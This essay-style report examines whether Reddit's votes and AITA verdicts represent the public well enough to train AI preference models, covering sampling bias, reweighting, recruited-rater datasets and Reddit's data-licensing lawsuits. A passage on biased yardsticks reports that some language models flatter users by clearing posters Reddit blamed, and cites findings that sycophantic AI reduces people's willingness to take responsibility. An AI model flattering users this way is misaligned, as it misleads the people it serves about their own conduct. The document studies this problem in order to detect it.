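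Sachdeva and van Nuenen point out that people who feel wronged are more likely to post than people who have done something obviously terrible, which partly explains why three quarters of posts end in NTA. The dilemmas are also usually domestic. *A large-scale investigation of everyday moral dilemmas* (Yudkin, Goodwin and colleagues, 2025) sorted the dilemmas in 369,161 AITA posts into 29 types. The most common, in 44.2% of posts, was doing something that a partner, relative or friend disapproved of. A test built on these posts will show little about moral judgement in areas such as medical ethics or the conduct of war.

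To see how typical the dilemmas were, Yudkin and colleagues asked 510 people, chosen to match the US census, to describe a time when they had worried about being in the wrong. Other participants then judged these stories. Types of dilemma common on AITA also tended to be common in this sample (a correlation of 0.73), and the types AITA's commenters condemned most tended to get harsher judgements from those judging the stories (0.68).

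This is the best evidence that the moral views of AITA's users are not peculiar to them, but it is based on averages for 29 types of dilemma. Both groups could agree that cheating is worse than failing to do a favour and still disagree about who was wrong in a particular quarrel. The participants also judged different stories, and the people matched to the census were those who supplied the stories. A correlation of 0.68 leaves more than half of the variation in condemnation between types unexplained.

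The voters are harder to assess. Sachdeva and van Nuenen describe AITA's users as overwhelmingly young and more often male, liberal and educated, but this is a guess that assumes they resemble Reddit's users in general. However, in the older comment archives, women wrote about half of the comments in the subreddit relationships, which covers many of the same problems as AITA.

For other countries, the closest evidence concerns Social Chemistry 101. Santy, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *NLPositionality*, had 612 volunteers from many countries rate the acceptability of 300 of its situations, and correlated each group's average ratings with the dataset's labels. They selected the situations partly for being controversial. Some of the results were:

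| Where participants had lived longest | Ratings collected | Correlation with the dataset |
|---|---|---|
| English-speaking countries | 8,289 | 0.76 |
| Confucian countries | 528 | 0.75 |
| Baltic countries | 140 | 0.73 |
| Protestant Europe | 706 | 0.65 |
| African and Islamic countries | 316 | 0.54 |
| Latin America | 281 | 0.45 |

Santy and colleagues conclude that the dataset best fits young, educated people from English-speaking countries. But people from English-speaking countries supplied about 28 ratings per situation, while those from Latin America supplied fewer than one. An average of so few ratings is noisy, which lowers its correlation with the dataset's labels. Noise can't be the only cause of the differences in fit, since the dataset fits the small Baltic group almost as well as the English-speaking one. The labels came from paid workers, so the study doesn't show whether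 people in Latin America would reject AITA's verdicts.

None of these studies compared Reddit's verdicts with a representative sample's verdicts on the same posts. Chen and colleagues came close, because their participants judged 135 AITA dilemmas before learning the commenters' opinions. Comparing those first verdicts with Reddit's would be a useful check, although the participants came from an online panel and the researchers deliberately included many controversial posts.

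AITA's comments are also blunter than people may be elsewhere, which is a problem for anyone who treats them as the normal human response. People post there to be judged, and the forum's verdict code has no gentle way to say that somebody was at fault. A friend might reach the same verdict but express it more kindly. The gap in wording that Cheng and colleagues measured could therefore come partly from the forum's bluntness. That can't explain all of it, though, because they found almost the same gap (47 points) on general requests for advice, using answers that people had written elsewhere.

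### When a biased yardstick is still useful

Even if AITA's verdicts are wrong fairly often, they can show that a model's errors mostly go one way. Suppose a representative sample of adults would overturn 15% of Reddit's YTA verdicts. A model that shared their standards would clear about 15% of the posters, not 42%. A difference in standards could explain the whole 42% only if the public would overturn that many verdicts too. That seems unlikely for a sample of ordinary family quarrels, though nobody has measured the true figure.

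The argument also needs evidence from posts with an NTA verdict. If a model clears 42% of the posters Reddit blamed but also blames 40% of those Reddit cleared, the pattern reflects poor judgement or very different standards rather than flattery. Among the older models that Sachdeva and van Nuenen tested, PaLM 2 and Claude Haiku blamed the poster about half as often as Reddit did, GPT-3.5 did so nearly twice as often, and Llama 2 blamed almost everybody. Not every model is lenient towards the user on these posts, so leniency is more informative when a particular model shows it.

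Errors in this direction are also worth catching because they can do harm. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that a single conversation with a sycophantic AI made people less willing to take responsibility for their part in a conflict. Their three experiments had 2,405 participants. AITA's verdicts can help a developer detect this problem even if they don't represent humanity, as long as they are accurate enough for a large excess of NTA answers in a model's output to stand out.

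The case for using the verdicts as a training target is much weaker. A model trained to match them learns every skew in the posts, the voters and the labelling method, and the data don't mark which verdicts other people would reject. Matching human judgements on selected scenarios may also be an inadequate test of moral reasoning, as Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar argue in *Beyond Verdicts* after reviewing 69 papers on the ethical competence of language models. A model could give the woman who wouldn't buy the contraception a YTA verdict either because it took the risk of pregnancy into account or because it gives nearly everyone that verdict, as Llama 2 did.

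## Can the skew be corrected?

Collecting millions of votes doesn't make up for the differences between Reddit's voters and the target population. More votes reduce random error, which comes from the luck of which individuals took part, but not the error that arises when people with one opinion are more likely to take part than people with another.

### Why more votes don't help

The statistician Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, derived an exact formula for the total error. Let $f$ be the fraction of the population that took part, $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the opinion across the whole population, and $\rho$ the correlation between taking part and holding the opinion. Then

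$$\text{sample average} - \text{population average} = \rho \times \sqrt{\frac{1-f}{f}} \times \sigma$$

This is an algebraic identity, so it holds no matter how people came to take part, as long as they answer truthfully. $\sigma$ is 0.5 for a yes-or-no question that splits the population evenly.

Meng's main example is polling before the 2016 US presidential election. Suppose that pollsters heard from 1% of eligible voters, or about 2.3 million people, and that exactly half of the population supported a candidate. Of every 10,000 supporters 95 answered, compared with 105 of every 10,000 other voters. The correlation is only about −0.005, but the error is

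$$-0.005 \times \sqrt{\frac{0.99}{0.01}} \times 0.5 \approx -0.025$$

so the polls put the candidate's support at 47.5%. A simple random sample of about 400 people would typically be just as far off. The usual margin of error for 2.3 million people is less than a tenth of a percentage point, so an analyst who trusted it would be almost certain of a wrong answer. Meng found a correlation of roughly this size for Donald Trump's supporters in a large survey from that year.

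In general, the size of the random sample that would do equally well is about

$$n_{\text{eff}} \approx \frac{f}{1-f} \times \frac{1}{\rho^2}$$

The number of people who took part matters only as a fraction of the population, and for a Reddit thread that fraction is tiny. For example, 2,000 people might choose between two comments in a population of 200 million, half of whom prefer comment A. If people who prefer A take part at a rate of 13 per million and the rest at 7 per million, A gets 65% of the choices. The correlation between preferring A and taking part is less than 0.001, but the 2,000 choices estimate the population's preference only as accurately as a random sample of about 11 people would.

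The result depends on which population is the target. Meng compares a dataset covering 80% of a population with a survey that samples 1% of it and gets a 60% response rate. The large dataset gives the better estimate unless its correlation is more than about 26 times the survey's. If most regular members of askbaking voted on a recipe, their votes would be a good guide to what members like but could still be a poor guide to what American adults like.

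Adding more preference pairs has the same limit, because the new pairs come with votes from the same kinds of people. In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) trained reward models on different amounts of data from four preference datasets, none of them from Reddit. On a general test, a model trained on 10,000 pairs from one dataset beat a model trained on 140,000 from another. When they swapped the winner and loser in a random 30% of the training pairs, the reward models kept between 79% and 95% of their accuracy. These random mistakes mostly made the models less confident without changing which response they preferred. A skew among voters is more dangerous because it pushes many labels in the same direction, and a model can learn the skew as if it were the preference.

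### Weighting people by age

Pollsters deal with unrepresentative samples by post-stratification. They divide people into groups and give each person in group $g$ the weight

$$w_g = \frac{\text{group's share of the population}}{\text{group's share of the sample}}$$

so that every group counts as much as it would in a representative sample. Pew Research Center's 2026 rates of Reddit use by age can serve as an example. Assume that the four age groups make up about 20%, 33%, 24% and 23% of American adults. These rounded shares are an assumption, but they fit the survey, since together with the age rates they imply that 25% of adults use Reddit, as Pew found. The last column is invented and gives the share of each group that prefers the blunter of two replies.

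| Age | Share of adults | Share of Reddit's adult users | Weight | Prefer the blunt reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 20% | 31.7% | 0.63 | 70% |
| 30–49 | 33% | 45.7% | 0.72 | 60% |
| 50–64 | 24% | 17.1% | 1.40 | 50% |
| 65 and over | 23% | 5.5% | 4.21 | 40% |

About 60% of Reddit's users prefer the blunt reply. Weighting the data lowers the figure to 55%, which is correct for the whole population.

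Weighting makes the estimate noisier. Among 1,000 randomly chosen users, about 55 are 65 or over, and their answers have to stand for 230 people. The standard formula for the number of equally weighted people who would give the same precision is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum w_i\right)^2}{\sum w_i^2}$$

which comes to about 600 here. Weighting by age therefore costs 40% of the sample, and weighting by education and party as well would probably cost more.

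That would be an acceptable trade-off if age were the only difference between Reddit's users and everyone else. The calculation assumed that a 70-year-old on Reddit has the same tastes as any other 70-year-old. Suppose instead that 55% of Reddit's older users prefer the blunt reply, compared with 40% of all older people. The unweighted figure is then 61% and the weighted one 58%, so weighting removes only about half of the error. Weighting also multiplies the influence of these unusual older users by more than four.

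Meng extends the error formula to weighted data. The uneven weights in this example would increase the error by about 29% if the correlation between taking part and holding the opinion stayed the same, so weighting reduces the error only if it lowers that correlation by more than about 23%. It often does, but Meng doubts that weighting can ever bring a large self-selected dataset close to the quality of a random sample.

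### Why this fails for most Reddit data

Correcting the skew would require weighting individual votes, but the public data contain only their combined score. Outside researchers therefore couldn't reweight any label in SHP, even if they knew the age of everyone who had ever written on Reddit. Reddit itself could reweight the votes of users whose age it knew.

Weighting is at least conceivable when a model learns to imitate comments, since each comment has an author's account name, but somebody would first have to infer the author's traits. The best models that Cinus and colleagues tested sort people into only two groups for each trait, such as older and younger. Given one man and one woman at random, the models can tell which is which a little more than 70% of the time. Their estimates of the share of women are off by 11 percentage points on average, which changes the weights a lot. If a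 model estimates that 40% of a subreddit's writers are women, each woman gets a weight of about 1.3. If the true share is 29%, the weight should be about 1.8, and if it is 51%, the women need no extra weight.

Correcting the skew also intrudes on users' privacy. Someone who asked for legal advice under an alias may not want a stranger to attach a guess about their sex, age and politics to that account. Cinus and colleagues recommend estimating the make-up of whole groups where possible, partly because a list of labels for individuals could do harm if third parties obtained it. But a developer can learn from a group estimate only that women are underrepresented. To give women's comments more weight, the developer has to identify those comments, which requires more intrusive guesses about individual users.

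Even perfect demographic information might not be enough to correct the skew. In the experiment by Oswald and colleagues, no demographic characteristic predicted who stayed silent, but the silent members were more likely to find the discussion toxic. Weighting the writers by age, sex and education would not have recovered the views of people who kept quiet because they disliked the atmosphere. None of the studies of Reddit's users compared the preferences of posters and non-posters of the same age and education, so the size of this problem is unknown.

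### Balancing subreddits and keeping the split

A developer can balance the subjects in a dataset without knowing who wrote the posts, because each post's subreddit indicates its subject. Deciding on the right balance is harder. One guide is how people use chatbots. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) surveyed people in late 2023, including 1,253 who had used language models. Of these, 49% had used them to look up facts or get an overview of a topic, 27% for help with programming, 25% for recipes, crafts and other hobbies, and 10% for medical guidance. These are shares of people, not of questions, and habits have surely changed since. Still, they don't support SHP's mix, which has nine times as many pairs about food as about medicine.

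Balancing the subjects in the training data doesn't correct the skew in who writes about each one. In the older comment archives, accounts with female names wrote about 53% of the classifiable comments in the relationships subreddit and 16% of those in programming. Mixing the two subreddits equally would bring women's overall share to about a third, but the model would still learn what makes a good programming answer mostly from men. Telling the model which subreddit a question comes from, as COMPO did, has the same limitation, because the model still learns to give the answers that subreddit's voters like.

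Another remedy is to keep the share of voters who preferred each comment, rather than recording only which comment won. These shares would still describe Reddit's voters and not the public, but they would show which labels a skew could plausibly have reversed. If 90% of voters prefer comment A, most of the population can prefer B only if people who like A are more than nine times as likely to vote as people who like B. If only 55% prefer A, a ratio of just over 1.2 is enough. A developer could therefore trust the lopsided pairs more and treat the close ones as undecided.

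For most Reddit data, only Reddit itself could do this, because outsiders can't work out the split from a score. Verdicts on r/AmItheAsshole are an exception because researchers can count them, though early comments may sway later ones and make the split more lopsided. A dataset of lopsided cases would also contain little information about questions that divide people, where it matters most whose preferences a model learns.

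### Recruiting people instead

Researchers who recruit their own participants can ask about their demographics. Kirk and colleagues recruited 1,500 people through Prolific, a website where people take part in paid studies. The participants were born in 75 countries and lived in 38. For the United States and the United Kingdom, the researchers used samples matched to the census by age, sex and ethnicity. Elsewhere, they balanced each country's participants by gender where they could.

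Each PRISM participant filled in a survey and was asked to hold six conversations with language models. Two could be about anything, two were about the participant's values, and two were about something controversial where they lived. Up to four of 21 models answered the opening message, and the participant rated each answer on a sliding scale from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The researchers gave no instructions about what made a response good. The dataset contains 8,011 conversations and 68,371 rated responses, each linked to the rater's anonymised profile.

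At £9 an hour, the participants' pay came to about £14,850, or 22 pence per rated response. That excludes the researchers' time, but it is cheap compared with commercial data. Lambert puts the price of a smaller contract with a data company, typically delivered over six weeks, at about $500,000. Kirk and colleagues think developers take preferences from sites such as Reddit partly because collecting feedback is expensive and complex.

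Model rankings changed considerably depending on who took part. Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among participants in the United States than it did overall. One version of Llama ranked seven places lower in Asia, and one version of Mistral ranked seven places higher in Africa, though some of these regional groups were small. Even a random sample of 100 participants was too small to separate the top ten models reliably. Conversation topics also affected the rankings, so some of the regional differences may reflect what people talked about.

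Kirk and colleagues also simulated letting a small group choose one model for everyone. When only men chose, people who weren't men tended to get a model they liked less. When 100 white Americans chose, the outcome was better on average for the whole US sample than when a representative group of 100 Americans chose, but worse for people who weren't white. No model was a majority favourite. The most popular one in the US sample had only a 45% chance of being a participant's top choice when it appeared with three others picked at random, so correcting a skew can still leave many people with a model that suits them badly.

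PRISM has its own skews. About 65% of participants were white, 59% had a degree, and nearly half lived in the United States or the United Kingdom. Only 7% were 65 or over. All had to be fluent in English. Every eligible Prolific worker in Africa lived in South Africa, and nearly everyone in the Middle Eastern group was from Israel. Only nine participants were born in India, too few to show what Indians want from a chatbot.

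*Community Alignment*, a dataset from Meta, goes further on languages, with about two thirds of its comparisons in languages other than English. Zhang, Milli and colleagues collected its 233,319 comparisons for *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) from 3,603 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, who were paid between $28 and $90 an hour depending on education and country. A subset of 2,215 people is balanced by age, gender and ethnicity within each country. At least ten people judged the responses to each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can see how far people disagree about the same responses.

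Zhang and colleagues had first found that language models' answers cover a narrower range of values than people's preferences do, a problem that better recruitment can't solve. They commissioned a separate survey of 15,000 people, with nationally representative samples from the same five countries. Participants chose between four responses to each of several everyday requests. Three of the responses were prepared to express different values, such as religious and traditional ones or secular ones. Preferences varied widely within every country. The researchers then gave the same requests to 21 language models, and nearly all the English answers leaned towards secular values and individual self-expression. Only 41% of participants had preferences within the range covered by these answers.

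People who want a religious response can't show that preference if every response they can choose from is secular. When the researchers drew four separate responses from a model, the set included a traditional one only 15% of the time on average. They raised this to 60% by asking a single model to write four responses at once that "represent diverse values". Models fine-tuned on these more varied responses could learn each set of values much better. They won about 70–90% of comparisons with the original model, while earlier methods had given results close to chance. An AI judge supplied the preferences in that experiment, so it shows that a model can learn from varied responses, but not that it learned what particular people wanted.

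Reddit may have an advantage here, because many different people write the replies to a question. But moderators remove some replies, early downvotes bury others, and people who expect a hostile reception may never write theirs. Nobody has measured the range of values in SHP's replies the way Zhang and colleagues measured it in the models' answers.

Including a group in a dataset also doesn't guarantee that a reward model will learn its preferences. For *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) trained a reward model 25 times on different parts of PRISM, and did the same with the English part of *Community Alignment*'s balanced subset. For each preference pair, they compared the model's accuracy when the pair was in its training data with its accuracy when it wasn't. A large gap means the model had memorised the pair instead of learning something that would have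 let it predict the choice.

In *Community Alignment*, the gap was especially large for people who had no more than a secondary education. Nearly all of them came from a second round of recruitment, which Meta added to include more people with less education. Verhoeven and colleagues found no difference in their command of English or in the subjects they discussed, so the cause is unclear. The reward models had evidently not learned to predict the choices of other people like them. In PRISM, a reward model's performance depended most on which language model had written each response. That suggests the reward model had learned to recognise the style of popular models, which would be useless for judging human replies on Reddit.

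### Are the alternatives less skewed?

PRISM and *Community Alignment* are unusually careful, so they aren't the fairest comparison for Reddit. Kirk and colleagues also compiled what earlier projects reported about their paid raters. The table combines these reports with estimates for Reddit's American visitors, based on Pew's 2026 survey. DeepMind's Sparrow was an early chatbot, and the "red-teaming" project paid people to provoke models into harmful answers.

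| Who supplied the data | People who gave details | Women | Aged 65 or over | With a degree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit's adult visitors in the US (estimated) | | 47% | 5–6% | about 50% |
| Raters of the TL;DR summaries | 21 | 62% | 0% | 85% |
| Main raters for an early Anthropic assistant | 28 | 46% | 0% | 71% |
| InstructGPT's raters | 19 | 42% | 0% | 89% |
| Participants in Anthropic's red-teaming | 115 | 52% | 2% | 64% |
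| Sparrow's raters | 533 | 54% | 3% | 100% |
| PRISM | 1,500 | 48% | 7% | 59% |

On age and education, the early paid raters were at least as unrepresentative of American adults as Reddit's visitors are now. There were also very few of them. The 28 people in the Anthropic row supplied more than 80% of that project's feedback, so a few workers' tastes could affect the result more than one voter's taste can on a busy subreddit. The paid groups were much closer to an even split between men and women, however, and the comparison understates Reddit's gender skew because it uses recent visitors. Men wrote most of the comments in the older archives, and nobody knows who voted on them.

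These figures describe early projects. Companies now hire larger professional workforces and seldom publish who is in them, so it is hard to say whether today's raters are more representative. The main advantage of paid raters over Reddit's voters is that a company can measure their skew, whatever it is, and adjust for it. It can ask raters about themselves, recruit the people who are missing and weight the answers. It can also have raters judge responses without seeing anyone else's choice, which removes the herding found in Reddit votes.

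Labels from an AI model cost even less. Lambert reports that many teams new to preference training skip human data and use AI feedback or existing reward models instead. In the comparison by Ivison and colleagues, AI labels improved a chatbot's average score far more than a much larger set of pairs from SHP-2 did. But that average covered skills such as coding and truthfulness, so it is weak evidence of whose tastes the labels represent.

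There is little direct evidence on that question. Zhang and colleagues found a secular leaning in the answers that models wrote, but a model that writes secular answers may still recognise when a religious user would prefer a different one. A small example that does involve labels comes from the making of PRISM, when Kirk and colleagues asked GPT-4 Turbo to sort participants' descriptions of their ethnicity into broad groups, and it put people who had written "american" under "white". Two of the researchers then checked all of its labels by hand. One such mistake doesn't establish a general bias, but a default assumption can enter thousands of labels at once, because a single model tends to repeat the same mistake where a thousand people would make somewhat different ones.

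Developers could ask a model to judge on behalf of a particular population. Santurkar and colleagues and Elle tried to steer models this way, with limited success, so developers would need to check the model's labels against the judgments of people from that population.

### Combining Reddit with recruited people

Reddit data and recruited data have different strengths, so it makes sense to use both, but the proportions matter. If a developer simply merged SHP with *Community Alignment*, Reddit's votes would supply 62% of the pairs, and a reward model trained on the mixture would tend to favour Reddit's preferences wherever the two sources disagreed. Meng recommends giving small, high-quality sources far more weight than their size suggests. In the invented case where 2,000 votes were as informative as a random sample of 11 people, the answers of 100 randomly chosen people would deserve about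 nine times as much weight as all 2,000 votes.

A developer can also train a model first on Reddit votes and then on choices made by recruited people, as Askell and colleagues did. The votes help the model distinguish careful answers from careless ones, and the later data can correct what it learned about people's preferences. The correction works only to the extent that the later data cover the questions on which Reddit's voters are unusual.

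A developer could also use recruited people to find those questions. Meng points out that nobody can estimate the correlation between taking part and holding an opinion from self-selected data alone, because everyone in the data took part. To get an outside measurement, the developer could draw 400 pairs at random from SHP and have 100 people judge each one without seeing the scores. At PRISM's rate of 22 pence per rating, the 40,000 judgements would cost less than £9,000. They would show roughly how often other people prefer the answer that scored lower on Reddit and, with enough pairs from each subject, whether this happens more with legal or medical answers than with baking ones. The developer could then keep the votes where the recruited people mostly agree with them and pay for new labels elsewhere. Workers on a site like Prolific aren't a random sample of the public either, so a claim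 about American adults would require a nationally representative panel like the one Zhang and colleagues used, probably at a higher price.

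## Who may collect Reddit data now, and on what terms?

A check like that is possible with SHP because Stanford published the pairs for anyone to download. Reddit has since blocked most of the ways researchers collected such data. Google and OpenAI pay for access to newer discussions, and Reddit is suing other companies it accuses of taking the text without paying.

### From free downloads to paid licences

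Until 2023, researchers could collect posts and comments for free through Reddit's API, an interface that lets programs request data directly. In SHP's licence note, the Stanford team write that they followed Reddit's API terms but had no written agreement or direct contact with the company. Those terms didn't let developers transfer or sublicense their permission to use the posts, so a company that downloads SHP today can't get Reddit's permission through Stanford. The team also knew of no licence for the Pushshift archive, and they take no responsibility for what others do with SHP.

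In April 2023, Reddit announced that it would charge heavy users of its API, and from July the price was $0.24 per 1,000 requests. The price alone would not have kept many researchers out. At 100 items per request, the batch size Baumgartner used, collecting the 6.25 billion posts and comments in the 2020 version of the Pushshift archive would take about 62.5 million requests and cost about $15,000. Permission was the bigger obstacle. In May, Reddit cut off Pushshift's access to the API, and later restored it only so that approved moderators could use the archive. The public lost its main source of new Reddit data, although copies of the older files continued to circulate.

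Reddit signed a licence with Google in early 2024 and one with OpenAI in May. The Next Web's *Reddit may cut Google off from its content* puts the total value of Reddit's content deals at $203 million when the company went public in March 2024, so the figure can't include OpenAI's licence. That summer, according to the journalism magazine CJR, Reddit blocked most crawlers, the programs that copy web pages in bulk, and began requiring AI companies to buy licences. Under its Public Content Policy, discussions are open to human readers by default, but commercial use requires permission. Licensees must also connect to a system that notifies them when a user deletes a post or comment, according to PPC Land.

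In 2024, Reddit began testing a separate programme through which academic researchers can apply for access to its data for non-commercial work. Approved researchers can study recent discussions, but unless Reddit also lets them publish the text, nobody else can repeat the analysis or train a model on the same data.

The licences bring in a small part of Reddit's income. EconoTimes' *Reddit Revenue Rises 53% as Search Referrals Fall Further* (2026) reports total revenue of $895 million for the third quarter of 2026, and Rijo reports advertising revenue of $847 million. The remaining $48 million, about 5%, came from the licences and smaller items such as subscriptions. For the same quarter a year earlier, Reddit (2025) reported $36 million in non-advertising revenue out of a total of $585 million. Non-advertising revenue therefore grew by a third in a year, but advertising revenue grew faster.

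This helps explain why Reddit cares about visitors as well as licence fees. If an AI system answers a question with Reddit's text, the reader may not visit the site, and Reddit then can't show them an advertisement. Referrals from search engines fell by more than a million a week on average in October 2026, according to EconoTimes. The Next Web reported in July that Reddit might cut Google off, even though Google is a paying customer. Quartz (2026) quoted more conciliatory remarks the same month from Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, who called the partnerships with Google and OpenAI "very meaningful to us".

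Reddit may soon close the site to logged-out readers too. Vargas (2026) reports in *Reddit Is Going Login Only. Blame Google* that the company planned to start testing a login-only version in the last quarter of 2026. It wanted to keep users engaged, target advertisements better and stop AI companies from automatically copying its pages (scraping).

### Reddit v. Anthropic

Reddit sued Anthropic in a San Francisco state court on 4 June 2025, alleging that the company had copied users' posts to train its chatbot, Claude. It could have tried to frame the dispute as one about copyright, but it made five claims under California law instead:

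| Claim | What Reddit alleges |
|---|---|
| Breach of contract | Anthropic broke the user agreement's ban on commercial scraping |
| Unjust enrichment | Anthropic profited by bypassing safeguards and misrepresenting its compliance |
| Trespass to chattels (interference with property) | Anthropic's bots intruded on Reddit's servers and impaired them |
| Interference with contract | Anthropic undermined the privacy terms between Reddit and its users |
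| Unfair competition | The same conduct was an unfair business practice |

In July 2024, an Anthropic spokesperson said Reddit had been on the company's crawler block list since mid-May. Reddit alleges that its logs show more than 100,000 visits by Anthropic's bots in the following months. It also complains that Anthropic never connected to the system for reporting deletions, so users can't tell whether the company still holds comments they have deleted. According to PPC Land, the remedies Reddit wants include damages and an order to stop commercial use of any technology derived from its content, which could include Claude.

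PPC Land also reports that the complaint relies on research from December 2021, co-authored by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, in which the company acknowledged training on Reddit comments. The date, co-author and subject match the alignment paper by Askell and colleagues, so this is almost certainly the paper Reddit means. It is good evidence that Anthropic used Reddit comments in research, but weak evidence about the alleged bot visits, because Askell and colleagues took their comments from the Pushshift archive more than two years before those visits.

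Reddit's argument about harm is mainly commercial. In its complaint, quoted in MediaPost's *Reddit Sues Anthropic For Allegedly Scraping Data To Train Chatbot*, Reddit argues that it has built a market for licensed content and that unlicensed use damages both this market and the protections it imposes on licensees. Anthropic told Fortune (2025) that it disagreed with the claims and would defend itself "vigorously".

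Anthropic moved the case to a federal court in July 2025, arguing that Reddit's claims were in substance about copying, which federal copyright law governs. The choice of law matters because American copyright law permits some unlicensed copying as fair use, a defence that has helped AI companies in cases about books. Fair use is not a defence to a claim for breach of contract. Vivek Jayaram, an intellectual property lawyer quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Tries to Keep Reddit Scraping Row in Federal Court*, said that Reddit wanted to avoid a copyright fight "because those claims are harder to prove".

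Federal copyright law overrides a state claim if the material is a kind that copyright covers and the state right is equivalent to one that copyright gives. Judge Trina Thompson agreed with Anthropic that Reddit's discussions meet the first condition. But she found that each of Reddit's five claims involved something beyond copying, such as a broken restriction on access or a breach of users' privacy terms. She signed an order on 28 March 2026 sending the case back to San Francisco. Crowell & Moring's *Northern District of California Court Holds State Tort and Contract Claims* (2026) explains her reasoning claim by claim.

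The judge decided where the case would be heard, not whether Anthropic did anything wrong, though some of her wording could easily suggest that she had found wrongdoing. She wrote that the user agreement bound both companies, and that Reddit had shown that Anthropic "knowingly and intentionally disrupted" Reddit's contracts with users. Rijo (2026) points out in *Anthropic loses bid to keep Reddit's 5 scraping claims in federal court* that these statements rest on Reddit's allegations, which Anthropic had not yet had to answer on the merits.

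At the hearing four days earlier, Anthropic's lawyer agreed with the judge that the user agreement lets bots onto the site but forbids scraping. He did not concede anything about what Anthropic did or whether it had accepted the agreement. He described Reddit's contract theory as "an allegation of a bargain". Reddit might find a bargain easier to prove if every reader had to log in, since people accept the user agreement when they open an account.

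### Reddit v. SerpApi and Perplexity

Reddit's other lawsuit is against companies that allegedly took its text from Google's search results without visiting Reddit. Reddit's *Complaint* (2025), filed in a New York federal court in October, names Perplexity, whose "answer engine" replies to questions with text and links, and three data-collection companies, SerpApi, Oxylabs and AWMProxy. Reddit alleges that in two weeks of July 2025 these three collected almost three billion pages of Google results containing its material.

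According to Reddit, Perplexity used SerpApi's tool to extract snippets of Reddit discussions and store them in a database, which its AI system draws on when it answers a question. This process, called retrieval, does not require training a model on the snippets. The case therefore bears only indirectly on preference training, but a similar argument could apply to anyone who collected training data in the same way.

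Reddit's main claims rely on the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), which forbids bypassing technical barriers that control access to copyrighted works. The barrier here is SearchGuard, which Google uses to tell human searchers from bots, for instance by setting puzzles. SerpApi and Perplexity asked the court to dismiss the case. When deciding such a request, a judge assumes the alleged facts are true and considers only whether they could support a claim.

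On 31 July 2026 the court let most of the DMCA claims go ahead. Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit Inc. v. SerpApi LLC* (2026) gives the fullest account of the ruling, including the court's answers to these objections:

| Objection | The court's answer |
|---|---|
| SearchGuard can't control access to text that any person can read | It can admit people and exclude bots, like a door that recognises a home's residents |
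| Snippets are too short for copyright | That rule covers names and slogans, not several sentences |
| Reddit doesn't own its users' copyrights | The law lets "any person injured" sue, and Reddit also wrote tens of thousands of posts itself |
| SearchGuard belongs to Google | Reddit plausibly gave Google broad authority to protect the content |

Perplexity had also argued that buying scraped data doesn't make the buyer liable. It complained of a "remarkable" number of steps between itself and the alleged misconduct, according to Bloomberg Law's *Perplexity Blasts Reddit's 'Daisy Chain' Site-Scraping Claims* (2026). The court replied that Perplexity could have bypassed SearchGuard directly, because Reddit alleged that Perplexity configured and ran the searches itself. This defence would be stronger for a company that only bought a finished dataset.

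The court dismissed one DMCA claim because SearchGuard restricts who can reach the text but not what they do with it. It also dismissed Reddit's claims for unjust enrichment and unfair competition, finding that they were about copying and that copyright law overrode them. Four months earlier, Thompson had reached the opposite conclusion about claims with the same names. One reason may be that Anthropic allegedly broke an agreement with Reddit, while SerpApi collected text from Google. But the judges also seem to disagree about whether bypassing technical safeguards matters to these claims. Thompson counted it in Reddit's favour, while the New York court held that bypassing SearchGuard made no difference.

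Google has had less success with a similar DMCA suit against SerpApi. A California judge dismissed it in July 2026 but allowed Google to refile. The New York court explained that Google had said only that it held licences, whereas Reddit had described the restrictions in its licences and Google's duty to prevent unauthorised access. Reddit's licence with Google therefore also supports its legal case against companies that don't pay. *Reddit DMCA anticircumvention decision strengthens the value of structured data licensing*, on the legal site internetcases, concludes that businesses with detailed licences are better placed to sue.

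The court in the New York case has not decided whether the allegations are true. In the latest development, Perplexity gave up trying to hire the law firm Proskauer Rose because Reddit raised concerns that the firm used to represent Reddit, according to Law360's *Proskauer Won't Rep Perplexity In Reddit Data-Scraping Suit*.

### Can Reddit fence off text that its users own?

Mike Masnick makes the broadest objection to the New York case in Techdirt's *Reddit's 'AI Scraping' Lawsuit Is An Attack On The Open Internet* (2025). Users keep the copyright in their posts and give Reddit a licence to use them in running the service. Masnick accepts that this licence might allow Reddit to sell access to Google, but not that it lets Reddit sue over users' copyrights. He also thinks that collecting search results and linking to the original discussions is how an open web is supposed to work, and that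 a win for Reddit would endanger search engines and archives.

The defendants make related arguments. In its motion to dismiss, Perplexity (2026) says its product draws on publicly available information. In a statement from SerpApi (2026), its founder, Julien Khaleghy, says that people posted on Reddit "publicly, freely, and in good faith" and that Reddit now wants to make money from their contributions.

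Reddit replies that it protects those people. Someone who writes about an addiction or a miscarriage may do so only because they can delete the post later, but deleting it doesn't remove a copy that a scraper has kept. The New York court gave this argument enough weight to accept damage to Reddit's reputation as a possible injury. Reddit can also point out that crawlers often send websites few visitors in return. PPC Land cites figures from the internet company Cloudflare showing that in July 2025 Anthropic's crawler fetched 38,000 pages for every visit it sent to a website, measured across many websites, not just Reddit.

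Both sides have a point, because owning text is different from controlling access to it. A user may own a comment and still have no practical way to let a university copy it in bulk if Reddit controls the only complete collection. Reddit's case for making data collectors respect deletions is more persuasive than its case for payment. It could require all of them to respect deletions without charging them, and a licence fee doesn't by itself protect anybody's privacy. Even a licensee that removes a deleted comment from its dataset can't easily remove what a model has already learned from that comment.

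Neither legal theory obviously applies to someone who downloads SHP from another website, because that person need not visit Reddit or bypass SearchGuard. The lawsuits are therefore a greater threat to new collection than to the continued use of old datasets. Users would still own the copyright in their comments, however.

### What outsiders can still check

Researchers can still use old Reddit datasets, but the site keeps changing. The TL;DR posts date from 2017 or earlier, and SHP ends in 2022. Some researchers have obtained newer comments, including comments from 2024 and 2025 that they checked for AI-written text, so Reddit hasn't completely closed the site to research. But they collected these comments to answer particular questions, and the comments don't replace a large public set of preference pairs.

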